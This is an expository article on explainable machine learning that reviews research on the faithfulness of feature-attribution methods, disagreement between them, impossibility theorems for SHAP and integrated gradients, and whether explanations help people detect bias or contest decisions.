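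Binder and colleagues also compared the randomization test with a removal test on 1,000 pictures, in which they replaced the highlighted regions with blurred copies. Guided backpropagation did substantially better than gradients, gradient times input and integrated gradients in the removal test, the reverse of its result in the randomization test. They acknowledge that the removal test is imperfect because it uses unnatural pictures. The randomization test has a similar limitation, since scrambling a network's layers produces models that nobody would deploy.

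### Why passing isn't enough

The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) calls the randomization test the bare minimum for an explanation method. A useless method can easily pass it. For example, a program could choose three words to highlight at random, seeding its random numbers with the model's weights. Any change to the weights would then produce a new highlight, but the highlights would be unrelated to how the model decides.

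Real methods can also pass this kind of test and still do badly on others. Plain gradients passed on pictures but did no better than random choice in Hooker and colleagues' retraining test. For BERT on film reviews, integrated gradients changed as they should when the model was altered, but with an unsuitable baseline they usually failed to rank a planted word first.

A faithful highlight can also stay the same when part of the model is randomized. Suppose the early layers of an image network filter out the surface of a lake. The later layers then receive no information about it, so it is irrelevant whether those layers are trained or random, and a faithful highlight should leave it unmarked in both cases. Binder and colleagues also randomized a single layer in a network whose connections let information bypass that layer. Both the outputs and the highlights barely changed. Because the outputs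 were nearly the same, a very different highlight would have been misleading.

A faithful method therefore has to pass the test only if the alteration changes what the model relies on. A tester can get some idea of whether it does by first comparing the outputs of the original and altered models. Binder and colleagues recommend using the test only to decide whether randomization has any effect on a method's highlights, and not to rank the methods that pass. A moderation site could run the test on its own classifier in an afternoon. If a randomized copy of the classifier gives very different scores but the method highlights the same words in every comment, the site should stop showing those highlights to the people whose comments it rejects.

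## Choosing when methods and tests disagree

Two explanation methods can both pass such a check and still highlight different words in the same comment. One might mark "mayor" as the reason for a rejection and the other "idiot". The moderation site must then decide whether to show the writer one highlight, both or neither. Past test results are only a rough guide, since a method that does well on one classifier often does badly on another.

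### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two of them almost always used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought it pointless to compare the scores themselves, because LIME and SHAP calculate different quantities. Instead, they compared which features ranked highest, in what order, and whether each counted for or against the decision.

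The researchers then measured disagreement among six methods. In one experiment, they compared the 11 words that each method scored highest when an LSTM sorted sentences from news articles by topic. Feature agreement is the share of these words that two methods have in common. Rank agreement counts only the shared words that are in the same position. If one method's top three are "idiot", "mayor", "the" and another's are "mayor", "idiot", "the", the feature agreement is 1 but the rank agreement is 1/3.

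Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods, but even two methods that picked the same 11 words would score only about 0.09 if they ordered them at random. Feature agreement, the share of top words two methods have in common, matters more for highlights, which usually don't show the order. It was 61 percent, or about seven words out of 11, for gradients and gradient times input, which agreed better than most pairs.

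Disagreement also depended on what counted as a feature. When the researchers divided photographs into large regions, the rankings from LIME and Kernel SHAP had a correlation of 0.90. When they treated each pixel as a feature, the rankings from integrated gradients and SmoothGrad had a correlation of 0.001.

### How people choose between them

In a separate online study, 25 people from universities and companies compared pairs of explanations for a network that predicted a defendant's risk score from seven features. When they thought the explanations disagreed, they chose Kernel SHAP 67 percent of the time and gradient times input 7 percent of the time. About a third of their reasons concerned the method's theory or how recent it was. In another third, they said one explanation fitted their intuition better, and in 23 percent, they said LIME and SHAP are the usual methods for tabular data.

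None of this is evidence that the chosen explanation was faithful, and choosing by intuition simply favors the more plausible one.

Fourteen participants had encountered disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no way to resolve the disagreement, and only two tried to measure faithfulness. The 86 percent that Krishna and colleagues report as lacking a principled approach are therefore 12 people.

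### Why methods disagree

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, show that eight common methods all do the same thing: they fit a linear formula to the black box. The methods differ in which inputs the formula has to fit, and in whether it has to match the model's outputs or its slopes. These are six of the eight:

| Method | Inputs that the formula has to fit |
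|---|---|
| Gradient | Inputs almost identical to the original |
| SmoothGrad | The original with random noise added |
| Integrated gradients | The whole input, scaled down by varying amounts |
| LIME | Copies with features removed, weighted by closeness to the original |
| Kernel SHAP | Copies with features removed, with Shapley weights |
| Leaving one feature out | Copies that show the effect of one feature at a time |

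If the black box is itself linear, one linear formula can fit it in every neighborhood of inputs. Otherwise, a formula that fits well in one neighborhood must fit badly in another. In what they call a "no free lunch" theorem, Han and colleagues prove that there is always a neighborhood where the formula's largest error is at least as big as the largest error of the best possible linear formula.

When two methods disagree, both may be right about different neighborhoods. Han and colleagues recommend choosing a method that would recover the black box exactly if the black box were linear. This favors gradients and SmoothGrad for continuous features, and LIME, Kernel SHAP and leaving one feature out for features that are either present or absent. If the moderation site wants to know how a word's presence affects the decision, it should therefore choose from the second group, but the advice doesn't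 determine which neighborhood within that group is right.

The result of a faithfulness test can depend on how the test alters features. Han and colleagues trained a network to predict life expectancy from 20 statistics about a country, then altered the features that each method ranked as least important. If a method ranks features well, altering these should hardly change the prediction. LIME, Kernel SHAP and integrated gradients did best when the test set the features to zero, but gradients and SmoothGrad did best when it added random noise.

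### What a score can't reveal about nearby inputs

SHAP and integrated gradients have a more serious limitation, which two models with a single feature t can illustrate. The baseline is t = 0, and the input we want to explain is t = 1:

| | f(t) = t | f(t) = 4t − 3t² |
|---|---|---|
| Output at t = 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Output at t = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients score | 1 | 1 |
| Slope at t = 1 | +1 | −2 |
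| Output at t = 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.77 |

The output of 4t − 3t² rises to 4/3 at t = 2/3 and then falls to 1 at t = 1. Its slope is 4 − 6t, which averages 1 between the baseline and the input, so the attribution score is also 1. Suppose an applicant can change t and wants a higher output. She should raise t if the model is f(t) = t and lower it if the model is f(t) = 4t − 3t², but she can't tell which to do from the score because it is 1 for both models. The score correctly measures how much the output changes from the baseline to her application, but she needs to know how it changes close to her application.

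Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that this is a general problem for methods with two properties. The first is completeness, which means that the scores add up to the difference between the model's output on the input being explained and its output on the baseline, or its average output on the baseline if that contains several inputs. Integrated gradients has this property.

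The other property, called linearity, applies when the model is a sum of functions of single features, f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + …. Each feature must then get the score it would get if its own function were the whole model. The functions don't have to be linear. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties.

Together, the properties require that feature i in any such sum get a score of fᵢ(xᵢ) minus the average of fᵢ on the baseline. This score depends on the values of fᵢ at the input and on the baseline, but not on whether fᵢ is rising or falling at the input. We can therefore change the shape of fᵢ near the input however we like and adjust it farther away to keep the score the same. Bilodeau and colleagues show that for any behavior near the input and any score, some model has both.

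The proof requires the feature to vary on a continuous scale, with part of the baseline lying outside the neighborhood we are asking about. It also requires the class of possible models to include functions with a few bends, as the class of neural networks does.

Suppose someone sees only the attribution scores and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as a feature increases. Let the specificity be the lowest probability of a correct answer for any rising model, and the sensitivity the lowest probability for any falling model. The theorem is:

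specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

Tossing a coin gives 0.5 + 0.5 = 1, so no way of reading the scores is guaranteed to do better than a coin.

The theorem describes the worst case, and the scores are still reliable for some models, such as those we know are linear. It doesn't cover plain gradients, which correctly give +1 and −2 in the example, though only for small enough changes. The proof also doesn't cover words that are either present or absent, but the same kind of error can happen there, since both methods gave "good" a score of 0 in "not good" even though deleting it changes the output.

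Bilodeau and colleagues also tested whether the problem arises in networks not designed to cause it. They trained ten networks on each of eight datasets and used attribution scores to predict whether increasing a feature would raise the output, and whether the output was sensitive to the feature. SHAP and integrated gradients predicted about as well as guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on tabular data. No method clearly beat guessing on images, but the features there were single pixels, which people rarely ask about.

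### Asking the model directly

The remedy that Bilodeau and colleagues propose is to state the question precisely and then run the model on the inputs that answer it. To find out whether an output is sensitive to a feature, we can try n random values of the feature near the original and see whether the output changes. If the output never changes by more than L times the change in the feature, the chance of detecting a real effect is at least:

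1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

Here ε is the smallest effect that matters and δ is the size of the range we search. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, five runs are enough to detect an effect 92 percent of the time, and the test never gives a false positive. The number of runs needed rises steeply when features have to change together. For ten features with the same settings, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that it takes about 20,000 runs to detect an effect more than 90 percent of the time.

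*When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) similarly concludes that explanations of single decisions provide no definite information about a complex model unless the developer guarantees that the model is simple or that the explanation stays the same for similar inputs. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scoring features individually can fail even for very simple functions if some features are correlated, and suggests scoring groups of features instead.

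### Objections to Shapley values

Another criticism of SHAP concerns features that couldn't have affected the decision. In *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) call a set of features an explanation if fixing all of them guarantees the decision and fixing only some of them would not. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

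One of their examples is a formula with three yes-or-no features, which we can read as a lending rule. The bank accepts returning customers if they repaid their last loan, and new customers if they have a guarantor. A returning customer who didn't repay applies with a guarantor, and the bank refuses her. The only explanation is that she is a returning customer and didn't repay. The guarantor is irrelevant because the bank considers guarantors only for new customers.

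If all eight combinations of the features are equally likely, the Shapley values toward acceptance are:

- returning customer: −1/4
- didn't repay: −3/8
- has a guarantor: +1/8

They add up to −1/2, the difference between her result of 0 and the average result of 1/2. The guarantor gets credit because the calculation also covers cases where we don't yet know that she is a returning customer. If we know nothing else about an applicant, a guarantor raises the chance of acceptance from 1/2 to 3/4. But this applicant would be wrong to conclude that her guarantor helped.

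Practical software adds further error. Huang and Marques-Silva compared the SHAP program's approximate results with exact Shapley values for classifiers where they could compute both, and found that even the order of the features almost never matched.

Defenders can reply that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports this objection and answers it with constructed classifiers in which a feature that matters most to the prediction gets a value of 0, while a feature that appears in no explanation and doesn't help change the decision gets the largest value. Shapley's formula still correctly divides the difference from the average in these cases, but they show that people shouldn't read the result as a list of what the decision depended on, which is how many people read a highlight.

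Another response is to keep the formula and change what goes into it. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* (2024) proposes several replacements for the expected score v(S) and concludes that the corrected scores are safe to use. Suppose, for illustration, that v(S) is 1 if the features in S guarantee the decision and 0 otherwise. In the lending example, being a returning customer and not having repaid then get 1/2 each, and the guarantor gets 0.

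The difficulty is finding out what guarantees a decision. Huang and Marques-Silva worked with functions small enough that they could list every input. They concede that their own measure of importance, which requires finding all the explanations, would be hard to compute for complex models.

### When the tests disagree too

Faithfulness tests can also contradict one another, so running one on each highlight may not tell a developer which to trust. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (Chan, Kong and Liang, 2022) compared four explanations of why a classifier judged "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well" to be positive. LIME came last on sufficiency but first on a test that counts how many top words must be removed before the decision changes. Leaving one word out had the reverse rankings.

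To compare the tests themselves, Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the probability that a test gives a better result to the more faithful of two explanations. Since they didn't know which explanations were faithful, they paired highlights from real methods with random scores and assumed that the real ones were more faithful. They used 8,000 pairs for each combination of model and dataset. The table gives averages over three datasets:

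| Test | BERT | Simpler network | Runs of the model per text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 77% | 76% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 74% | 75% | 5 |
| Does the score rise steadily as words return, least important first? | 73% | 75% | 87 |
| Do higher-scoring words cause larger falls in the score? | 67% | 71% | 87 |
| Share of words to remove before the decision changes | 68% | 64% | 39 |
| Does removing the top word change the decision? | 8% | 10% | 1 |

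The last row is low mainly because of ties, which count as failures. Removing one word seldom changes the decision, so the real and random highlights usually get the same result.

Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency, which did well and need few runs. Even these tests rated random scores as high as or higher than the real method's scores in about a quarter of the pairs. Some of those ratings may be correct, because real methods sometimes produce highlights that are worse than random. The comparison also shows only that a test can often tell a real method's scores from random ones. The moderation site has to choose between two serious methods, which is harder, and a test with 77 percent diagnosticity against random scores may do much worse at that.

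In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) replaced random scores with explanations that they had better grounds to label faithful or unfaithful. They made two versions of a model that give the same answer for different reasons. They edited the information in one version to make Rihanna a researcher and in the other to make her a lawyer, so both answer no when asked whether she is a singer. The explanation "She is a researcher" is then faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second. The study covered explanations that language models write in sentences, so its numerical results don't apply to highlights, but the same design could.

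In a comparison of seven tests on two models and four tasks, no test beat the guessing level of 0.50 in all eight cases. The most reliable one, which rewords the explanation and checks whether the answer stays the same, was significantly better than guessing in five of the eight. Another, which replaces the explanation with dots, scored 0.82 with one model and 0.28 with the other on the fact-checking questions.

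Tests with only a yes or no result scored close to zero, again largely because of ties. When the researchers measured how far the model's scores moved instead, the result for the same test with dots rose from 0.01 to 0.82. Developers can also test highlights this way, by measuring changes in the model's score instead of checking only whether its decision flips. Some of the failures may be due to the setup. The alterations apparently didn't work on the task that used analogies between capital cities, so the supposedly faithful explanations there may not have been faithful.

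### Agreement isn't evidence of faithfulness

Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, tested whether agreement between methods is a good reason to trust what they highlight. They studied features inside a language model rather than words. To get these features from GPT-2 Small, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down the numbers in one layer of a network into thousands of features that people can more easily interpret. They trained a small classifier on the features to predict whether a film review was positive, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score how much 116 of them contributed to its predictions.

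The three methods agreed moderately to strongly, with rank correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. The researchers then amplified one feature at a time and measured how this shifted the language model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. The attribution scores correlated at only 0.20 to 0.28 with the size of the shift and did not correlate significantly with its direction.

The researchers also edited reviews so that they knew what had changed. When they added a positive or negative clause, SHAP could distinguish the changed features from the others, scoring 0.79, where guessing scores 0.5. It scored 0.52 when they deleted the only emotional word. Similarly, the image methods often failed to show that a decision depended on the absence of a watermark.

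In this experiment, the scores explain the small classifier while the interventions act on the language model, so a perfect explanation of the classifier could still fail to predict what the language model does. The study also covers only one small model and one task. Even when methods agree, they should not be counted as independent evidence. When Xie and Al-Moubayed used a linear classifier, the three methods agreed perfectly because their formulas become identical for linear models, so they would have agreed whatever the language model was doing.

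### The choices a careful user has

The best way to learn the effect of a particular change is to make it and run the model. If a writer asks whether the comment would pass without "idiot", the site can delete the word and check the new result. This takes one run, and no attribution method can give a more accurate answer.

When nobody knows which change to try, a highlight can suggest one. The site should then pick a method whose neighborhood fits the question, and choose the settings before seeing the results to avoid picking whichever highlight looks best. It can first try the method on a similar classifier with a planted reason, as Zhou and colleagues recommend. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency are sensible tests for comparing methods, but a small difference in scores shouldn't determine which one to use.

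Averaging the results of several methods is harder to justify. If two methods score "good" in "not good" as −1 and 0 because they measure different things, the average, −0.5, measures neither. *Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) suggests training the model so that explanation methods agree more. Users would then see fewer conflicting highlights, but the training changes the model, and methods that agree can still all be wrong.

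Averaging feature scores over many models can make sense. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that when features are correlated and equally good models rank them differently, no ranking can order all the features, stay the same across these models and be faithful to each of them. The paper proposes averaging the scores over many models and leaving features within a correlated group unordered. A bank could use the averages to learn which kinds of information matter in its data. They are much less useful to a customer whom one particular model refused, because they don't describe that model.

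People who need a guarantee can use logic-based explanations, such as the sets that Huang and Marques-Silva define. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) reviews this work and recommends it for high-stakes decisions. The guarantee is very useful to someone contesting a refusal, but it is easiest to obtain for small models, which need explaining least.

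The remaining option is to show no highlight. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* finds it hard to imagine that current explanations of single decisions would be appropriate under the EU's AI Act. Mindful Modeler's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* accepts many criticisms of SHAP and similar methods as guidance for research, but objects to the "explainability perfectionism" of refusing to use them until every definition is settled. Which view is more convincing depends on who will see the highlight. A developer misled by a highlight loses a few minutes and discovers the error by rerunning the model. A person whose comment or loan application has been rejected usually can't rerun anything, so the site or bank should check the highlighted reason before sending it.

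## Using highlights to look for errors and unfair treatment

Faithful highlights may not reveal discrimination, even though detecting it is one of the main reasons people give for wanting explanations. Suppose a bank checks every highlighted reason before sending it and finds them all faithful. Its customers then know what the model used in their own cases, but they may still not find out that the bank approves men far more often than women.

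### A faithful highlight and unequal approval rates

The figures in this example are invented. A lender's model starts every applicant at 100 points, takes off 30 for a career break in the past five years and 40 for a missed payment, and approves anyone who has at least 75 points left. It also reads the applicant's sex, but gives it 0 points. One in five applicants has missed a payment, whatever their sex and whether or not they have had a career break. Career breaks, however, are much more common among the women:

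| | 1,000 men | 1,000 women |
|---|---|---|
| Had a career break | 100 | 500 |
| Missed a payment | 200 | 200 |
| Approved | 720 | 400 |

The model approves 72 percent of the men, because 90 percent had no career break and 80 percent of those missed no payment (0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72). It approves 40 percent of the women, because 50 percent had no career break and 80 percent of those missed no payment (0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40).

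A woman with a career break and no missed payments has 70 points, so the model refuses her. Compared with an applicant who has no career break and no missed payments, her attribution scores are −30 for the career break, 0 for missed payments and 0 for sex. Anyone with access to the model can confirm that she passes if they delete the career break, and that changing the recorded sex makes no difference to her or to any other applicant. The highlight on "career break" is completely faithful, but it does not show that career breaks are a proxy for sex, or that women get loans little more than half as often as men.

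An auditor can discover this by comparing outcomes. Goyal, Baumler and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Explanations on Fairness in Human-AI Decision-Making*, use this measure:

parity = women's approval rate / men's approval rate

The ratio here is 0.40/0.72, or 0.56. According to Goyal and colleagues, a ratio below 0.8 counts as evidence of adverse impact under American anti-discrimination law.

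The lender might reply that people with career breaks are less likely to repay. To test this, the auditor has to compare men and women who would repay. Suppose that everyone without a missed payment would repay and everyone else would default. Then 800 men and 800 women would repay, and the model approves 720 of those men (90 percent) but only 400 of those women (50 percent). In that case, the lender's reply is wrong.

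Comparing repayment rates between the lender's male and female customers would not reveal the problem. Everyone the model approves repays, so both rates are 100 percent. This is also the easiest comparison of outcomes to make, because the lender never learns whether the people it refused would have repaid.

Once the auditor knows each applicant's sex, the highlights become more useful. A career break appears in 500 of the 600 refusals of women but in only 100 of the 280 refusals of men, which suggests where to look. Daish, Dix and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making*, describe a more direct method. It shuffles one feature at a time among all the applicants and measures how much of the gap between the groups disappears:

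contribution of feature j = S − (1/K) × Σ Sₖⱼ

S is the original gap, K is the number of shuffles, and Sₖⱼ is the gap after shuffle k of feature j. The method was applied to gaps in accuracy, but it also works for approval rates. The original gap is 72 − 40 = 32 percentage points. Shuffling the career breaks gives both groups a break rate of about 30 percent, so both approval rates become about 56 percent and the gap disappears. The career break contributes all 32 points. Shuffling the sex column changes no decisions, so sex contributes 0. The result explains the gap between the groups rather than one person's refusal. The auditor must still decide whether the lender has a good reason to use career breaks.

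A large score for sex doesn't prove that outcomes are unequal, either, because attribution scores show whether a model uses sex, not whether its results differ by sex. If the lender gives every woman 10 extra points, women with a career break and no missed payments pass with 80. The model then approves 80 percent of women and 72 percent of men, so the rates are closer than when it ignored sex. A faithful explanation would show that the model uses sex, which Goyal and colleagues say American law forbids in lending. Men with career breaks could also fairly complain that the model refuses them but accepts women with the same history.

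### What researchers claim for explanations

Researchers have often confused these questions. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2023), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, examined 175 articles and found some that treated a low score for a sensitive feature as a guarantee of equal approval rates. They sorted the articles' claims into seven kinds and collected objections to each:

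| Claimed benefit of explanations | Main objection |
|---|---|
| They make systems fair | Fairness has several conflicting meanings, and people can understand a system that is still unfair |
| They reveal unfair treatment | The score for a sensitive feature doesn't determine whether groups get equal results |
| They show where unfairness comes from | The answer depends on assumptions about fairness that researchers often leave unstated |
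| They help developers remove it | Reducing the score for a sensitive feature leaves its proxies in place |
| They help people judge fairness | The company usually controls the explanation, and even an accurate one can mislead |
| They make people feel fairly treated | People can feel fairly treated by an unfair system |
| They let people apply their own idea of fairness | Feature scores are a poor guide to when someone should overrule the system |

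Deck and colleagues conclude that many of the claims are vague, lack a moral argument, or expect more than current methods can do. They also cite an earlier review of more than 100 publications, which found that only some supported their claims with experiments. Their own database search dates from September 2022, so the survey doesn't cover most of the newer work.

Their objection about moral arguments also applies to the lender. Someone who thinks the model only needs to ignore sex assumes that differences between the groups, such as the number of career breaks, result from personal choices. If women take more breaks because others expect them to care for children, the same rule looks much less fair. An attribution score cannot settle whether the rule is fair. Removing sex from a model can even make its decisions less fair if another feature means different things for different groups.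 For example, wealthier students can pay for training and retake an admissions test, so the same score may predict different college results for different groups.

The survey does not rule out a narrower use for explanations. When people already agree on which features a model may use, a faithful explanation can help them check whether the model uses others.

### When explanations are more accurate for some groups

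The lender's explanations were equally faithful for everyone because the model just adds up points. Explanations of more complicated models are approximations that may be more faithful for one group than for another.

Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured this on four datasets. They trained a logistic regression and a neural network on each, and fitted surrogate models to imitate them. Then they counted how often the surrogate's decision matched the original model's, separately for each group. The table gives the average difference between groups for LIME, in percentage points:

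| What the model predicts | People | Groups | Logistic regression | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income above $50,000 | 48,842 | Sex | 2.4 | 20.6 |
| Passing the bar exam | 20,427 | Race (five groups) | 1.5 | 12.2 |
| Death in intensive care | 21,139 | Sex | 1.1 | 1.4 |
| Reoffending | 6,150 | Race (two groups) | 0.3 | 2.4 |

For the bar exam, LIME's match with the neural network was 21.4 points lower for the worst-off racial group than for students overall, a gap that an average over all students would not show.

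The gaps were mostly small for logistic regression, which LIME's linear formulas fit well. They also depend on the measure. For the income network, the gap between the sexes was 20.6 points when the researchers compared yes-or-no decisions, but only 3.0 points when they measured how well the surrogate's scores separated the network's positive decisions from its negative ones. The group with the worse explanations can be the majority. On the income data, that group was 6.9 points below the overall average and 20.6 points below the other group, which implies that it made up about two-thirds of the people.

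SHAP had no gaps when it used all the features, because its scores then add up to the model's output for every person. Gaps appeared when the explanation covered only some of the features, as a highlight usually does.

Balagopalan and colleagues also prove that such errors can hide unequal treatment. A group's approval rate according to the surrogate is its real approval rate plus the surrogate's average error for that group. Subtracting one group from the other gives:

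surrogate's gap − model's gap = average error for men − average error for women

Suppose a neural network approves 72 percent of men and 40 percent of women, but its surrogate predicts 65 and 50 percent. The surrogate is 7 points too low for men and 10 points too high for women, so an auditor who examines only the surrogate sees a gap of 15 points instead of 32. If it had been 7 points too low for both groups, it would have shown the correct gap. An accurate estimate of the gap therefore requires the average errors to be equal across groups, not necessarily small.

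Retraining the surrogates with a focus on the cases they got wrong reduced the gaps for LIME and neural networks on three of the four datasets, but not on the reoffending data. Giving each group equal weight when training decision trees as surrogates made little difference on most datasets.

In *Fairness via Explanation Quality*, Dai, Upadhyay and colleagues (2022) used six methods to explain a logistic regression and a neural network on data about German borrowers, school students and criminal defendants. They compared explanations for men and women in the first two datasets and for racial groups in the third. Besides faithfulness, they measured whether similar people got similar explanations, whether repeated runs gave the same result, and how many features received a substantial score.

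They found a statistically significant difference between groups in 30 of 162 combinations of dataset, model, method and measure, or 18.5 percent. Chance alone would produce about eight. But each comparison used only five random divisions of the data, and five results per group normally can't produce a p-value below about 0.008, so none of the 30 would remain significant after a strict correction for running 162 tests. The overall pattern is therefore better evidence than any single result. Eleven of the 30 are differences in the number of features, which isn't necessarily a fault, since a model may really use more features for one group.

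The studies tested different things, which may explain why they seem to disagree about which methods are worst. Balagopalan and colleagues found large gaps for LIME and none for SHAP with all the features, while Dai and colleagues found significant differences in 30 percent of the SHAP comparisons and 11 percent of the LIME ones. Balagopalan and colleagues checked whether an explanation reproduces the model's output. In their main test of faithfulness, Dai and colleagues added noise to every feature except the five with the highest scores and checked whether the output stayed the same. An explanation can reproduce the output perfectly and still give the wrong features the highest scores.

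Dai and colleagues describe how such differences could harm patients. Suppose a diagnostic model relies on the name of the hospital. If the explanations show this for men but cite fever and heart rate for women, doctors will learn to distrust the model only when they treat men. Balagopalan and colleagues simulated a similar effect for law school admissions and estimated that unequal explanations could cause more than 200 wrong decisions among 60,000 applicants. That figure is only illustrative, because their assumptions about how explanations affect people came from experiments on a different task.

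Equal accuracy across groups might not be enough to make explanations fair. In *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, Popoola and Sheppard (2026) argue that every group should be equally able to understand explanations and act on them. They also argue that observed data can't establish whether explanations are fair without assumptions about what causes what.

### Whether explanations help people catch mistakes

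Even a faithful highlight is of little use if readers can't do anything with it. Sun distinguishes an explanation's utility, or how well it helps people achieve their goal, from its faithfulness and plausibility. Results are mixed when the goal is to catch a model's mistakes. Goyal and colleagues cite experiments in which explanations helped people, for instance to answer trivia questions more accurately, and others in which people who saw explanations did worse than people alone or the AI alone.

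In an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, which Daish and colleagues summarize, explanations made people more willing to accept the AI's advice but no more accurate. An invented example shows how this can happen. An AI gives 100 yes-or-no answers, of which 80 are right and 20 are wrong:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers that people accept | 68 | 76 |
| Wrong answers that people reject | 12 | 4 |
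| Correct decisions | 80 | 80 |

People are equally accurate in both cases, but with explanations they catch only 4 of the AI's mistakes instead of 12. Someone who wants highlights as a safeguard against errors therefore needs the second row as well as overall accuracy.

Dai and colleagues cite an experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues in which models meant to be readable made people worse at detecting and correcting the models' mistakes, possibly because there was too much information to take in.

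### Whether people correct a biased model

Goyal and colleagues' experiment comes closest to the lender example. They took about 14,000 real loans from the lending website Prosper and assigned each borrower a sex, so that two in five women and three in five men had repaid on time. They trained a logistic regression on these data, and it learned to favor men. In another version, the model received the borrower's university instead of their sex. Some of the universities were women's colleges, so university was a proxy for sex.

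The study recruited 350 people in the United States online. Each participant saw ten applicants with the model's predictions and judged whether each applicant would repay on time. The model always predicted repayment for two of the five women and three of the five men, a parity of 0.67. For 206 of the participants, a chart also showed how much each visible feature had counted for or against the applicant. The charts were accurate because they came directly from the model's weights, but they left out nine features that the participants didn't see.

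Charts that included the applicant's sex made people more likely to recognize that the model was unfair, but charts that included the university had no significant effect on their view of the model's fairness. In both versions, people who saw charts approved fewer women than people who didn't, so their decisions were less fair. Goyal and colleagues suggest that explanations may help people rationalize a biased prediction instead of challenging it.

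The charts also made people more accurate, but the researchers had built the difference between men and women into the data, so anyone who copied the model's bias counted as more accurate.

Before judging ten more applicants, all participants learned that the model had approved women at only about 65 percent of the rate for men. Some of those in the university version also learned which universities were associated with women. Without the charts, this information made people notice the unfairness but didn't make their decisions significantly fairer. People in the university version who had the charts both noticed the unfairness and made fairer decisions.

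This second set always came after the first, so practice might explain some of the improvement, though people without charts had the same practice and didn't improve significantly. More likely, people learned from the approval rates that there was a problem, then used the charts to see which applicants it affected. When the charts showed sex itself, people also approved more women after learning of the bias, but the improvement in parity wasn't significant.

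Noticing a sensitive feature can also lead people to make the wrong corrections. Goyal and colleagues summarize an experiment by Schoeffer and colleagues in which highlights on protected features made people consider the AI less fair. People who thought it less fair overruled it more often, even when this made the results less fair. A highlight on "woman" shows that the model used the applicant's sex, but not whether its decision about her was wrong. Goyal and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and colleagues in which explanations led people to make more unfair decisions, even after the researchers removed the AI's predictions and explanations.

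In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and Zhang (2019) tested different styles of explanation on more than 160 online workers. Some styles were better at exposing problems with a whole model, and others at exposing unequal treatment in particular cases. Some simply increased people's confidence that the algorithm was fair. People's existing opinions about algorithms also affected their reactions.

Daish and colleagues tried showing people the model's bias directly. Forty-eight people decided whether to grant parole to fictional candidates without help, with an AI's recommendations, and with recommendations plus a chart of the AI's bias against an ethnic group. Each person did all three, in an order that varied from person to person. Participants' accuracy differed between Black and white candidates by an average of 26.6 percentage points without help, 16.7 with recommendations and 11.1 with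 the charts. The researchers take this as evidence that the charts made people fairer.

But participants made 8 decisions without help, 16 with recommendations and 32 with the charts, and small samples produce larger differences by chance. Someone who is right 60 percent of the time, about the average in this study, whatever the candidate's race would still be more accurate for one group than the other by chance. The gap would average about 27 points with four candidates from each group, 19 with eight and 14 with 16. These figures are close to the reported ones, so the results don't show that the charts reduced bias. Daish and colleagues say that a simulation they ran beforehand found no significant effect of the unequal numbers, but this calculation suggests that the effect is large.

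The charts were also hard to read. Even after watching a short instructional video, participants correctly identified the amount of bias only 65 percent of the time and its direction 60 percent of the time. Agreement with the AI fell from 58.9 to 56.6 percent, which could easily be chance. The AI's recommendations were right exactly half the time and the charts were generated from random numbers, so participants could not have used the charts to find the wrong recommendations. A fairer test would use a real model and the same number of decisions in each condition.

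### Explanations that make people trust a decision

A person who wants to contest a decision needs to know whether something is wrong with it, but an explanation may instead persuade them to give up. The press release *People trust unfavourable AI-assisted court decisions* (ResponseSource, 2026) describes a study in which researchers at University College Dublin and Trinity College Dublin asked 859 British adults to imagine that a court had decided against them with the help of AI. One group learned how the AI worked, another learned how it had reached its recommendation, and a third received no explanation.

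On a seven-point scale, confidence that the process was reliable rose from 2.82 without an explanation to 4.22 with one. Intention to appeal fell from 5.26 to 4.46 for people who learned how the AI worked, and to 4.33 for those who learned how it had reached the recommendation. The researchers attribute most of the increase in trust to a feeling that the court had treated people with respect.

Greater acceptance is a benefit if the decision was right, but if it was wrong, the same explanation makes an appeal less likely. The release reports no test of whether participants could tell a right decision from a wrong one, and participants only imagined losing a case, which is different from losing one. The figures therefore show that explanations can make a decision more acceptable, but not that they help people recognize a wrong one.

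In an online experiment by Pfeuffer with 929 people, a favorable outcome was the strongest predictor of how fair and trustworthy people found an AI system. Deck and colleagues cite a study in which explanations increased trust and perceived fairness even when the system's description suggested that it was unfair. They argue that explanations should instead help people judge correctly whether a system is fair.

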